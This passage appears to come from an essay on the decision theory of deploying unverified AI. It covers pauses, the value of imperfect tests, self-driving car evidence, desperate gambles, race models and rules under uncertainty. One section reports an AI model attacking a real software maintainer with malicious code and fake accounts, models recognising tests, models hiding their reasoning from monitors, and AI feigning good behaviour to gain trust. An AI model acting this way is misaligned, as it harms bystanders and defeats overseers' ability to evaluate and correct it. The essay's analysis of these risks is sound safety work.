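The obvious worry is that a developer will build the system quickly and then skip the pause before launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, the system would normally take five years to build, and safety research during that time cuts the risk by 5% a year. A developer that builds the system at once and then pauses for 1.3 years launches at a risk of 26%. If it skips the pause, it launches at 50%, which is worse than the 39% it would have reached by building on the normal schedule with no pause.

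There are good reasons to doubt that a 1.3-year pause would happen. A developer that is ahead can use its lead to take extra precautions, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he also says that current leads are only a few months, so a 1.3-year pause would probably require an agreement between competitors or action by governments. He warns that official pauses can backfire too, if development moves to less careful places or a temporary ban becomes permanent. These risks are reasons to design a pause well, and they apply more strongly to long pauses than to short ones.

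The burst of safety progress is an assumption. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives it some support. The company had its model Claude train other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and privacy violations. Claude found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable, which is the sort of help Bostrom has in mind. However, Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging", and a better benchmark score lowers the risk of launching only if the model also behaves better outside the benchmark.

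### What a test is worth

Waiting can be valuable even if nobody improves the system in the meantime, because people may learn whether it is already safe. Economists call this option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that option value gives people a reason to put off acts they can't undo, such as clearing a wilderness, even if they don't dislike risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the idea to business investment. A company that builds a factory today gives up the chance to wait a year and learn whether people want its product, and it should count that loss as part of the cost of building.

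Suppose 30% of patients in an epidemic survive under the status quo. An unverified AI system for choosing treatments is equally likely to be good, in which case everyone survives, or bad, in which case no one does. Deploying it now raises patients' chance of survival from 30% to 50%.

Now suppose a test passes 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones. The hospital deploys the system if it passes and otherwise keeps to the status quo. There are three ways for a patient to end up surviving or dying:

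- The system is good and passes (0.5 × 0.9 = 45%). The patient survives.
- The system is bad and passes (0.5 × 0.2 = 10%). The patient dies.
- The system fails, whether it is good or bad (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 45%). The patient has a 30% chance of survival.

The overall chance of survival is 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 58.5%. The test adds 8.5 percentage points, even though it is far from perfect. A perfect test would raise the chance to 65%.

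The hospital loses some of this if patients die during the test. Testing is still worthwhile unless the delay destroys more than about 14.5% of the value, since 58.5% × (1 − 0.145) is 50%. At the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's model, that allows a little over six years for testing. In an epidemic that kills 10% of the remaining patients every week, it allows about a week and a half, so the hospital would have time for only a very quick trial.

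The value of the test also depends on the status quo itself, even if the test takes no time at all:

| Survival under the status quo | Best result without the test | Result with the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% (deploy) | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 50% (deploy) | 58.5% | 8.5 points |
| 50% | 50% (either) | 67.5% | 17.5 points |
| 70% | 70% (don't deploy) | 76.5% | 6.5 points |

In the top row, the test is worthless because it can't change the decision. A system that fails still has an 11% chance of being good, which is better than the 10% chance of survival under the status quo, so the hospital should deploy it anyway. This is the best version of premise 4. If things are bad enough, the test result doesn't matter. But they have to be very bad, and even then a slightly better test would be worth running. If it passed 95% of good systems instead of 90%, a failed system would have only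 about a 6% chance of being good, and the hospital should keep the status quo if the system failed.

The test is most valuable at 50%, where the hospital would otherwise not know whether to deploy. People who find it hardest to choose between a grim status quo and an unverified system therefore have the most reason to test.

All of this assumes deploying is irreversible. If the hospital can switch the system off as soon as patients start dying, it keeps most of the option value while using the system, so it loses much less by deploying early.

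### Tests that decide the launch date

Bostrom also adds tests to his model of superintelligence. The developer doesn't know the system's starting risk and considers seven values between 1% and 99% equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, the developer runs a test, and the chance of failing it equals the system's current risk. A system with a 20% risk, for example, passes four times out of five.

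Such a test is crude but informative for someone who starts out knowing so little. The average risk across the seven values is 50%. Ignoring any safety progress, a single pass would lower it to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%.

The best plan is then to launch early if the tests keep going well and wait if they don't, rather than to fix a date in advance. In a scenario where the system exists today and safety progress soon slows to 5% a year, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows only to 10% a year, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years, at a slightly higher risk, because the developer no longer has to wait just in case the system is terrible. People who want to deploy quickly therefore also have a reason to want good tests.

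The gains from testing look small, at most 3.6% of expected value in the eight scenarios Bostrom reports. He attributes this mainly to the tests being rare and weak. At the rates he assumes, only two or three tests would happen in the first 1.3 years, and then about one every four years. More frequent tests would presumably be worth more. He also notes that testing has value only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results. A company that has already announced its launch date would therefore gain very little from a test.

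In the model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. This may not be true of real AI systems.

### How much tests of current AI reveal

According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's misalignment tests. The result became less reassuring when researchers found that the model had realised it was being tested.

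The reverse problem occurred in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked uninvolved people during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results for models from other companies were similar but less pronounced.

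Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model has written that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do just as much damage as one that doesn't.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The same scores could come from better training, which would mean the models are safer, or from a greater awareness of being evaluated, which would mean the test has become less reliable.

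Developers can also spoil a test by training for it. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test. Misbehaviour on that test fell, but separate audits found no improvement. Anthropic calls this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. However, the improvement from training on documents about the company's principles and stories about admirable AIs did carry over to very different situations.

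Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers have become more concerned about this as models have grown more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These methods would help a great deal if they work on the most capable systems.

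Current tests catch some serious faults. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its audits could detect models it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. It has also made its automated test scenarios more realistic, so they are harder for models to recognise as tests. Covert sabotage is harder to detect, and detecting it matters most for a superintelligence.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much damage this does. If the hospital's test passes more than about 77% of bad systems, instead of 20%, the test is worthless and the hospital might as well deploy at once.

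A misleading test is worse than a worthless one if people still trust it, and it does the most harm to people whose status quo was tolerable. Suppose the test passes 90% of bad systems, but the hospital thinks it passes only 20%. With a status quo survival rate of 70%, the hospital would have been right not to deploy the system without the test. If the system passes, the hospital wrongly believes it is 82% likely to be good and deploys it. A patient's overall chance of survival falls from 70% to 52%.

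Failing a test can be very informative even when passing it isn't. If a test passes 99% of good systems and 90% of bad ones, a pass raises the chance that the system is good from 50% to only 52%, while a failure lowers it to 9%. Something like this is probably true of many current alignment tests, so failing one is a good reason to stop a deployment, even though passing one is a poor reason to go ahead.

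If a test would reveal little about whether the system is safe, there is no point in waiting for that test. But weak tests also weaken premise 2 and make it more worthwhile to spend time developing better ones. Someone arguing for early deployment can't dismiss the tests as too weak to be worth running and then rely on a good score to show that the system is probably safe.

### When only use can verify

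Sometimes only real use can settle whether a system is safe. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

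The following year, Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argued against waiting for nearly perfect cars. They simulated what would happen if the United States allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and compared this with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early deployment generally saved more lives, in some scenarios hundreds of thousands over several decades. A small improvement starts saving lives right away, and the cars get better as they gain experience.

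The two studies are hard to apply together. To allow cars once they are 10% safer, regulators have to know when cars reach that point, and detecting a 10% improvement from deaths alone would take tens of billions of miles of driving. A country that followed the 2017 argument would have to rely on other evidence, such as simulations, minor crashes and tests with a human ready to take the wheel.

For one company, at least, the evidence arrived sooner than we would expect from those numbers. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By its own analysis, its cars had around 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. This took much less driving to detect because the difference was far larger than 10% and because injuries are dozens of times more common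 than deaths. Deaths were still too rare to judge, since human drivers would have caused only one or two over that distance at the rate RAND used.

Waymo's record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safe. In October 2023, a driverless car from its competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. The accident was terrible for the pedestrian, but the public learned from it, and the authorities were able to take the cars off the road.

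Early use of self-driving cars was reasonable because companies could begin with a few cars in a few places and stop if they turned out to be dangerous. Even if the cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, the first million miles would have caused about 0.1 deaths on average, a small harm compared with what people stood to gain from the knowledge. A dire status quo had little to do with why this worked, since most journeys were already safe.

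The same approach suits many other AI systems. A hospital can use a new diagnostic tool on one ward, with doctors checking its results, and a company can let an AI agent handle small purchases before it handles large ones. This verifies the system only if it fails in similar ways on a small scale and a large one. An advanced AI, unlike a self-driving car, might behave well at first so that people will trust it with more. A long record of good behaviour in minor tasks would then be poor evidence about what it would do once nobody could switch it off.

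## Why those with little to lose take bad gambles

A desperate gamble is a risky choice that people make because they expect the safe choice to end badly. They may need to reach a target that the safe choice can't reach. They may get to keep any winnings while somebody else bears most of any loss. Or they may find a certain loss so hard to accept that they prefer a worse gamble. People in all three positions tend to say they have nothing to lose. But only the need to reach a target is a good reason to gamble, and it applies less often than it seems to.

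### Needing to reach a target

A gambler has $10 and must repay $20 to somebody dangerous by morning. Her only chance of getting it is to bet on red at American roulette, which doubles her stake 18 times out of 38. If she puts all $10 on one spin, she has a 47.4% chance of reaching $20. If she bets $1 at a time until she has either $20 or nothing, her chance is only about 26%. The general formula is

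1 / (1 + (q/p)^n)

where p is the chance of winning each bet, q is the chance of losing it, and n is the number of bets her $10 would cover. With 10-cent bets, her chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. The casino keeps about 5 cents of every dollar staked, on average, and small bets mean staking far more dollars. Someone betting $1 at a time makes about 92 bets before finishing.

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage called the better strategy bold play. The gambler always bets everything she has, or just enough to reach her target if that is less. As *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* recounts, they proved that when the odds are against her, bold play gives her the best chance of reaching the target.

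The threshold formula explains why she should bet at all. To her, $10 is as useless as nothing, so the status quo and failure have the same value. The threshold probability is therefore zero, and any chance of success justifies the bet. A tourist with $10 and no debts should keep the money, even though the wheel is the same.

Bold play also makes sense only if the odds stay bad. If they favour the gambler, small bets are better, as *In three months, I'll be in Vegas* (2013) points out. With a 52.6% chance of winning each spin, $1 bets would get her to $20 about 74% of the time. Unlike the roulette player, a developer that can make its AI system safer by waiting can improve its odds.

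Even a deteriorating situation doesn't always justify the boldest gamble. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* describes a gambler whose debt to a loan shark grows every time he places a bet. Mathematicians have found cases in which he shouldn't bet as much as possible, even though the growing debt seems an obvious reason to finish quickly.

### The desperation threshold

Something similar may explain why some studies find that poor people avoid risk while others find that they seek it. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, argue that both findings can be right because some basic needs must be met in full. Paying half the rent, for example, may not prevent an eviction. Someone just short of the rent therefore has good reason to gamble, since losing a little more changes nothing, while someone who can just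 afford it should avoid even favourable gambles. The level of resources that separates the two is called the desperation threshold.

The same researchers had tested this idea in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025). They surveyed 472 French and British adults every month for up to a year, asking them to make hypothetical choices between a 50% chance of €800 and various certain sums. They classed people who accepted none of the seven gambles as risk avoiders and those who accepted more than four as risk takers. Accepting more than four meant turning down a certain €500 for a gamble worth €400 on average.

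| Responses | Risk takers | Risk avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6% | 17% |
| The 5% who felt least secure | 12% | 24% |
| The 5% with the lowest income relative to unavoidable bills | 8% | 35% |

Both kinds of extreme behaviour were more common among the worst off, although the small rise in risk taking among those with the lowest incomes could easily be due to chance. The model also predicts a V-shaped pattern, in which risk taking first falls as people get poorer and then rises again at the very bottom. This pattern appeared for how secure people felt, but only with one of two statistical methods, and it didn't appear for their actual income and bills.

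People may know about savings and future expenses that the survey missed, in which case their feelings are the better measure of their finances. But as the researchers acknowledge, someone who is panicking for another reason might both report worse finances and gamble more. This matters for premise 6 because if panic can produce the same behaviour as real need, an actor's willingness to gamble is poor evidence that its situation is desperate.

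In *Living on the Edge* (2026), Wolff, Carbuccia and colleagues surveyed 300 people in Britain and interviewed 14 people in France with very low incomes. Most of those close to the threshold but still above it were cautious. Risky or antisocial acts such as stealing were rare, and happened when people were in severe hardship with no outside help. Many others got through a bad month with help from family or public services, which is the kind of better remedy that premise 1 requires us to rule out.

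Being in serious trouble can therefore be a reason for more caution. A hospital that is overstretched but still treating its patients has a lot to lose from a faulty AI tool, and so does a company that is losing customers but can still pay its staff. To justify a gamble by pointing to a target, an actor has to be risking something of its own, and it has to show that it can't reach the target safely and that falling further short would do little harm.

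### Keeping the winnings and passing on the losses

A bank has assets of 90 and debts of 100. If it closes today, its creditors get 90 and its owners get nothing. Its managers could instead put everything into an investment with a 20% chance of growing to 150 and an 80% chance of shrinking to 40. This is a bad investment, because on average it turns 90 into 62 (0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 40). But if it succeeds, the owners keep the 50 left after paying the debts, and if it fails, they are no worse off than if the bank had closed.

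| | Value now | Average value after the gamble | Chance of success needed to make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | 10 | Anything above zero |
| Creditors | 90 | 52 | 83% |
| Owners and creditors together | 90 | 62 | 45% |

Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The owners' calculation looks just like the roulette player's, since the threshold is zero for both. But the bank still has 90 to lose, and all of it belongs to other people. If the bank had assets of 130, the owners would have 30 of their own at stake, and they would refuse the same investment because it would leave them with an average of only 10.

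The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s is the standard example. The associations had lent money for decades at fixed rates, and when interest rates soared, many became insolvent. Regulators let hundreds of them stay open. The government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to care what the associations did with the money, and many associations grew quickly by lending for speculative property projects. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. The economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in 1993 that some owners were looting their associations rather than gambling, by paying themselves as much as they could before the collapse. Either way, the owners could profit because somebody else was covering the losses.

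Leaders at war can be in the same position. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) model this formally, with a head of state who knows more than the public about a foreign intervention. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat has a reason to keep fighting even when victory is unlikely, because other people die in the extra fighting. The political scientist Hein Goemans later found this pattern in Germany during the First World War. Its rulers expected even a moderate defeat to end their power, so they had little more to lose from a total one. They raised their war aims as their prospects worsened, and in 1917 they gambled on unrestricted submarine warfare, which helped bring the United States into the war.

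However, companies in trouble often do the opposite. Gilje (2016) found in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* that firms reduced investment risk as they approached financial distress. The reduction was most common among firms with short-term debt, bank loans and strict loan conditions. *In the Path of the Storm* examined industrial firms after hurricanes had damaged their finances. Moderately distressed firms moved into riskier lines of business at their creditors' expense, but more distressed firms, if anything, moved into safer ones.

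The incentive to gamble with other people's money is real, but it doesn't always lead to gambling. A bank that has to renew a company's loan next year can refuse if the company starts taking wild risks. The savers of the 1980s had no such reason to pay attention because their deposits were insured, and the regulators who should have acted for them were slow to do so. The most important factor seems to be whether the people who would bear the loss, or somebody acting for them, can see the gamble coming and stop it.

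### Refusing to accept a loss

People also gamble to avoid losses when they are staking only their own money and have no target to reach. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, based on simple choices they had put to students and university staff. In one problem, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble lost 3,200 on average.

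Another pair of problems shows that the preference depends on the description:

- **Described as a gain.** People imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a certain 500 more and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. 84% took the certain 500.
- **Described as a loss.** People imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a certain loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. 69% took the gamble.

In both problems, the cautious choice leaves people with 1,500, and the gamble leaves them with either 1,000 or 2,000. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than by what they end up with. Each further loss also hurts less than the one before. Losing 4,000 feels only a little worse than losing 3,000, so people will risk the larger loss for a chance of losing nothing.

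People take bad gambles to avoid a loss only when the loss is likely. Eighty-three percent of people preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, the same preference that leads people to buy insurance. Prospect theory therefore predicts that people will choose most recklessly when a serious loss looks almost certain, as it does to anyone who believes the status quo is dire.

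Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, is an epidemic that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Given a choice between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% of participants chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same programmes as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble.

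These results have held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and Alí, 2020) repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results replicated for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. The Many Labs project repeated the epidemic question in 2014 and found the effect again, at roughly half its original size. The questions are hypothetical, so they are better evidence of a general tendency than of how a government would act with lives at stake.

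A gamble that people choose for this reason may still be a good one, but their willingness to take it isn't evidence that it is. Describing the outcomes differently is a useful check. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery makes the status quo look like a loss that superintelligence might prevent, while the comparison with Russian roulette makes it look like safety that superintelligence would endanger. Neither comparison changes how many years of life are at stake, so a person who supports a launch after hearing one and opposes it after hearing the other should return to the estimates of those years.

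### A state that is behind in AI

A state that is losing an AI race may believe that it has to win, like the roulette player. Suppose it is sure to lose unless it deploys an untested system now. Let winning be worth 0, a disaster that ruins everyone −1, and losing −e, so that e measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. If the state deploys, it has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster. Otherwise, it loses, as it would have done anyway. By its own values, the state should deploy if

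w × e > d × (1 − e)

With a 10% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the gamble is worthwhile only if losing is more than two-thirds as bad as disaster. If losing is as bad as disaster, any chance of winning justifies the gamble. A state that calls its rival's victory "existential" is claiming that losing would be that bad. But a country that comes second will usually still have its people, its territory and most of its wealth, so it still has a lot to lose in a disaster.

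*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models races that develop over time and reaches a similar conclusion. A state that is behind cuts corners on safety if it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough to have a real chance. If it is less hostile or much less capable, it waits until it catches up. The most dangerous competitor is therefore a highly hostile rival that is moderately far behind, and the shared risk can fall if that rival catches up.

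A rival like this also makes the leader less careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Raising safety reduces speed by the same amount. If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead, because at any higher level its closest rival would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster if e is 0.5, but only 30% if e is 1.

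Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study whether two states would keep to a pause. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the winner gets everything and the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both states pause. The frontrunner could raise its chance to 92% by breaking the pause, while the laggard could raise its own from 27% to 62%, a gain almost twice as large. According to the paper's formulas, the frontrunner keeps to the pause if a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as winning would be good, while the laggard does so only if a catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad. If coming second were worth half as much as winning, the laggard's threshold would drop to 0.9, so promising to share the benefits of AI with the loser could do a lot to make a pause last.

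Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, a state can't protect itself by waiting if a rival is about to deploy and a disaster would ruin them both. It faces the cost of disaster whether it deploys or waits, so that cost cancels out of its decision, and even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the cost doesn't cancel out, because pausing makes a catastrophe less likely. The two models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint reduces the danger, which could well vary from one race to another.

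### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play competing technology companies in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and choosing Unsafe less often reduced that chance in proportion.

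How safely people played didn't differ significantly between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%, although the researchers had expected safer play at 90%. People's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Their opponents' choices mattered more. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

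Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed. After both players had chosen Safe, the effect of race position was barely significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. Players who were far behind may also have been reasoning correctly rather than panicking. Under the rules, only those who won or tied could lose their earnings, so someone who was going to lose anyway risked nothing by choosing Unsafe.

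Nobody outside the game could get hurt, so the experiment can't show how people gamble when others would bear the losses. For real companies, prospect theory suggests that one that once led in AI and is now third will probably feel that it is losing, while a start-up that has just reached third place may feel that it is winning. If the two have the same prospects but the former leader takes bigger risks, its disappointment is probably the reason.

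### Who pays if a company's gamble fails

A company that is behind its rivals often resembles the insolvent bank. Suppose it will go bankrupt if it finishes testing its AI system, because a rival will have taken its customers by then. If it releases the system now, there is a 30% chance that the company will be worth $10 billion and a 5% chance that the system will do $100 billion of damage to other people. Otherwise, the company goes bankrupt without hurting anyone. On average, releasing the system gains the owners $3 billion and costs everyone else $5 billion.

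Making the company legally liable for the damage would barely change its decision, because it couldn't pay $100 billion. Requiring it to buy full insurance before the release would work better. A fair premium would be $5 billion, which is more than the release is worth to the owners. Tan recommends combining liability with sharing the winner's prize, but concedes that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster. Somebody has to be able to stop the release of a system that might cause one.

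Companies that aren't failing can also take bad gambles. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When the market is large enough, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Each would be better off if they all slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone. These firms need an agreement that binds their competitors too. A failing company gambling for resurrection would also welcome limits on its competitors, but it would still want to release its own system.

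States have several of these problems at once. A government that causes an AI disaster would suffer along with its citizens, so it has more reason for caution than the bank's owners did. But it may give little weight to deaths in other countries, and a leader who is about to lose power may not fully count even the citizens' losses. When such a leader says that the nation has nothing to lose, its citizens might disagree.

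The firms in Gilje's study took fewer risks when their lenders could impose conditions. Most of the people a dangerous AI system would harm have no contract with its developer and may never learn that the developer skipped a test. A regulator that could see the test results and delay the release would give them some of the protection that a bank gets from strict loan conditions.

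## Choosing when the odds cannot be estimated

The threshold formula gives the chance of success a gamble needs, but the decision-maker must estimate the actual chance separately. An unverified AI system may have no track record on which to base that estimate, in which case premise 2 depends on a guess.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines risk as a situation in which people know the possible outcomes and can give each one a probability. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities, and under ignorance, they don't even know all the outcomes. Economists often call the second case Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921.

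The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives several reasons why it may be impossible to estimate an event's probability. The event may be new and unrepeatable, it may depend on parts of a system that interact unpredictably, or it may have too many causes for anyone to identify in advance. All of these apply to superintelligence. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for picking one.

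The economist Milton Friedman didn't accept that there are cases where the odds cannot be estimated. He thought we could treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strange noises imply probabilities too. A company that launches an untested system shows that it considers the odds favorable, but its choice gives nobody else a reason to trust its estimate.

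Sunstein accepts that total uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually give at least a range for the odds. That is probably true of most ordinary AI systems. A hospital, for example, can test an X-ray tool on old scans and see how similar tools have performed elsewhere.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Suppose that deploying a system is worth 100 if the system is good and −100 if it is bad. Keeping the status quo is worth 10, or −20 if the status quo is dire. By the threshold formula, deploying needs a 55% chance that the system is good in the better status quo and a 40% chance in the dire one, but nobody knows the actual chance.

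One rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an outcome is how much worse it is than the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances.

| Status quo | Option | If the system is good | If the system is bad | Worst case | Largest regret |
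|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 | Deploy | 100 | −100 | −100 | 110 |
| Worth 10 | Don't deploy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Worth −20 | Deploy | 100 | −100 | −100 | 80 |
| Worth −20 | Don't deploy | −20 | −20 | −20 | 120 |

When the status quo is worth 10, maximin and minimax regret both rule out deploying. When it is worth −20, maximin still rules it out, because −20 is better than the −100 that would result from deploying a bad system. Minimax regret supports deploying, because the regret from missing out on a good system would be 120, compared with 80 from deploying a bad one.

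Under maximin, the benefits of success make no difference. Even if success were worth a million instead of 100, maximin would favor deployment only if the status quo were worth less than −100. So a dire status quo justifies deployment under maximin only if failure can't make things worse than they would be anyway, which is a very strong version of premise 3.

Minimax regret makes more allowance for a bad status quo, but it involves a hidden guess about the odds. In this table, it favours deploying whenever the status quo is worth less than 0, the midpoint between success and failure. Maximising expected value with an assumed 50% chance of success gives the same result.

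The principle of insufficient reason makes that guess explicit by treating all possibilities as equally likely when nobody knows better. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. The result also depends on how we count the possibilities. If we divide bad systems into careless ones and deceptive ones, the chance of a good system drops from one half to one third. The expected value of deploying then falls from 0 to about −33, below even the dire status quo.

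The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging each option's best and worst cases, with a weight that reflects how optimistic the decision-maker is. Under this rule, a decision-maker should deploy in the better status quo if they give the best case more than 55% of the weight, and in the dire one if they give it more than 40%. These weights equal the threshold probabilities, so people who disagree about the odds would have the same disagreement about how optimistic to be.

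The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of an untested remedy in a dire situation. A lake is dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail because the lake will die regardless. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, minimax regret favours adding the chemical. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because adding the chemical could result in both a dead lake and sick animals. Hansson thinks this is the properly precautionary choice. Others prefer minimax regret because it takes account of the benefits people give up by being careful.

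### When experts can give a range

A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to decide. Suppose experts agree only that the system's chance of success is between 45% and 80%. If the status quo is worth −20, deploying has the higher expected value whenever that chance exceeds 40%, which it does across the whole range. Sunstein recommends this kind of reasoning, called breakeven analysis, when uncertainty is bounded. A worsening status quo can therefore make deploying the better choice even if the experts never agree on the odds.

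If the status quo is worth 10, deploying needs 55%, which falls inside the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes several rules for this situation. A cautious rule, gamma-maximin, judges each option by the lowest expected value the range allows. For deploying, that is −10, so the rule selects the status quo. A more permissive rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that would be best at some probability in the range, so either choice is acceptable.

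A compromise is to combine the lowest expected value with a best estimate, giving the estimate more weight when the evidence for it is stronger. If the best estimate is 60%, deploying is worth 20 by that estimate and −10 at the bottom of the range. The decision-maker should then deploy only if the best estimate gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Under this rule, a test can justify deployment even if it leaves the estimate at 60%, because the estimate is now more reliable and gets more weight.

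None of this helps much if the range is very wide. Sunstein treats a range of 1% to 99% as close to complete uncertainty, and with a range that wide the permissive rule would allow almost anything.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

People who agree on the odds can still reasonably disagree about a gamble. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that rational choice depends on how much people value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how much weight they give to worse outcomes compared with better ones. The usual theory leaves out the third factor. Her alternative, which includes it, is called risk-weighted expected utility.

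The calculation starts with the worst outcome, which the decision-maker is sure to get at least, and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability. If the system has a 60% chance of success, deploying guarantees at least −100 and offers a 60% chance of a further 200, so it is worth

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28

Suppose deploying an AI system has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100. The expected value is 20, but a cautious person who squares the probability of success would value the gamble at −28. That person should therefore keep a status quo worth 10, and even one worth −20. Squaring has the same effect as imagining the gamble played twice and counting only the worse result. It raises the chance of success that deployment must exceed from 55% to 74% in the better status quo, and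 from 40% to 63% in the dire one. A risk-seeking person who used the square root of the probability would value the same gamble at about 55.

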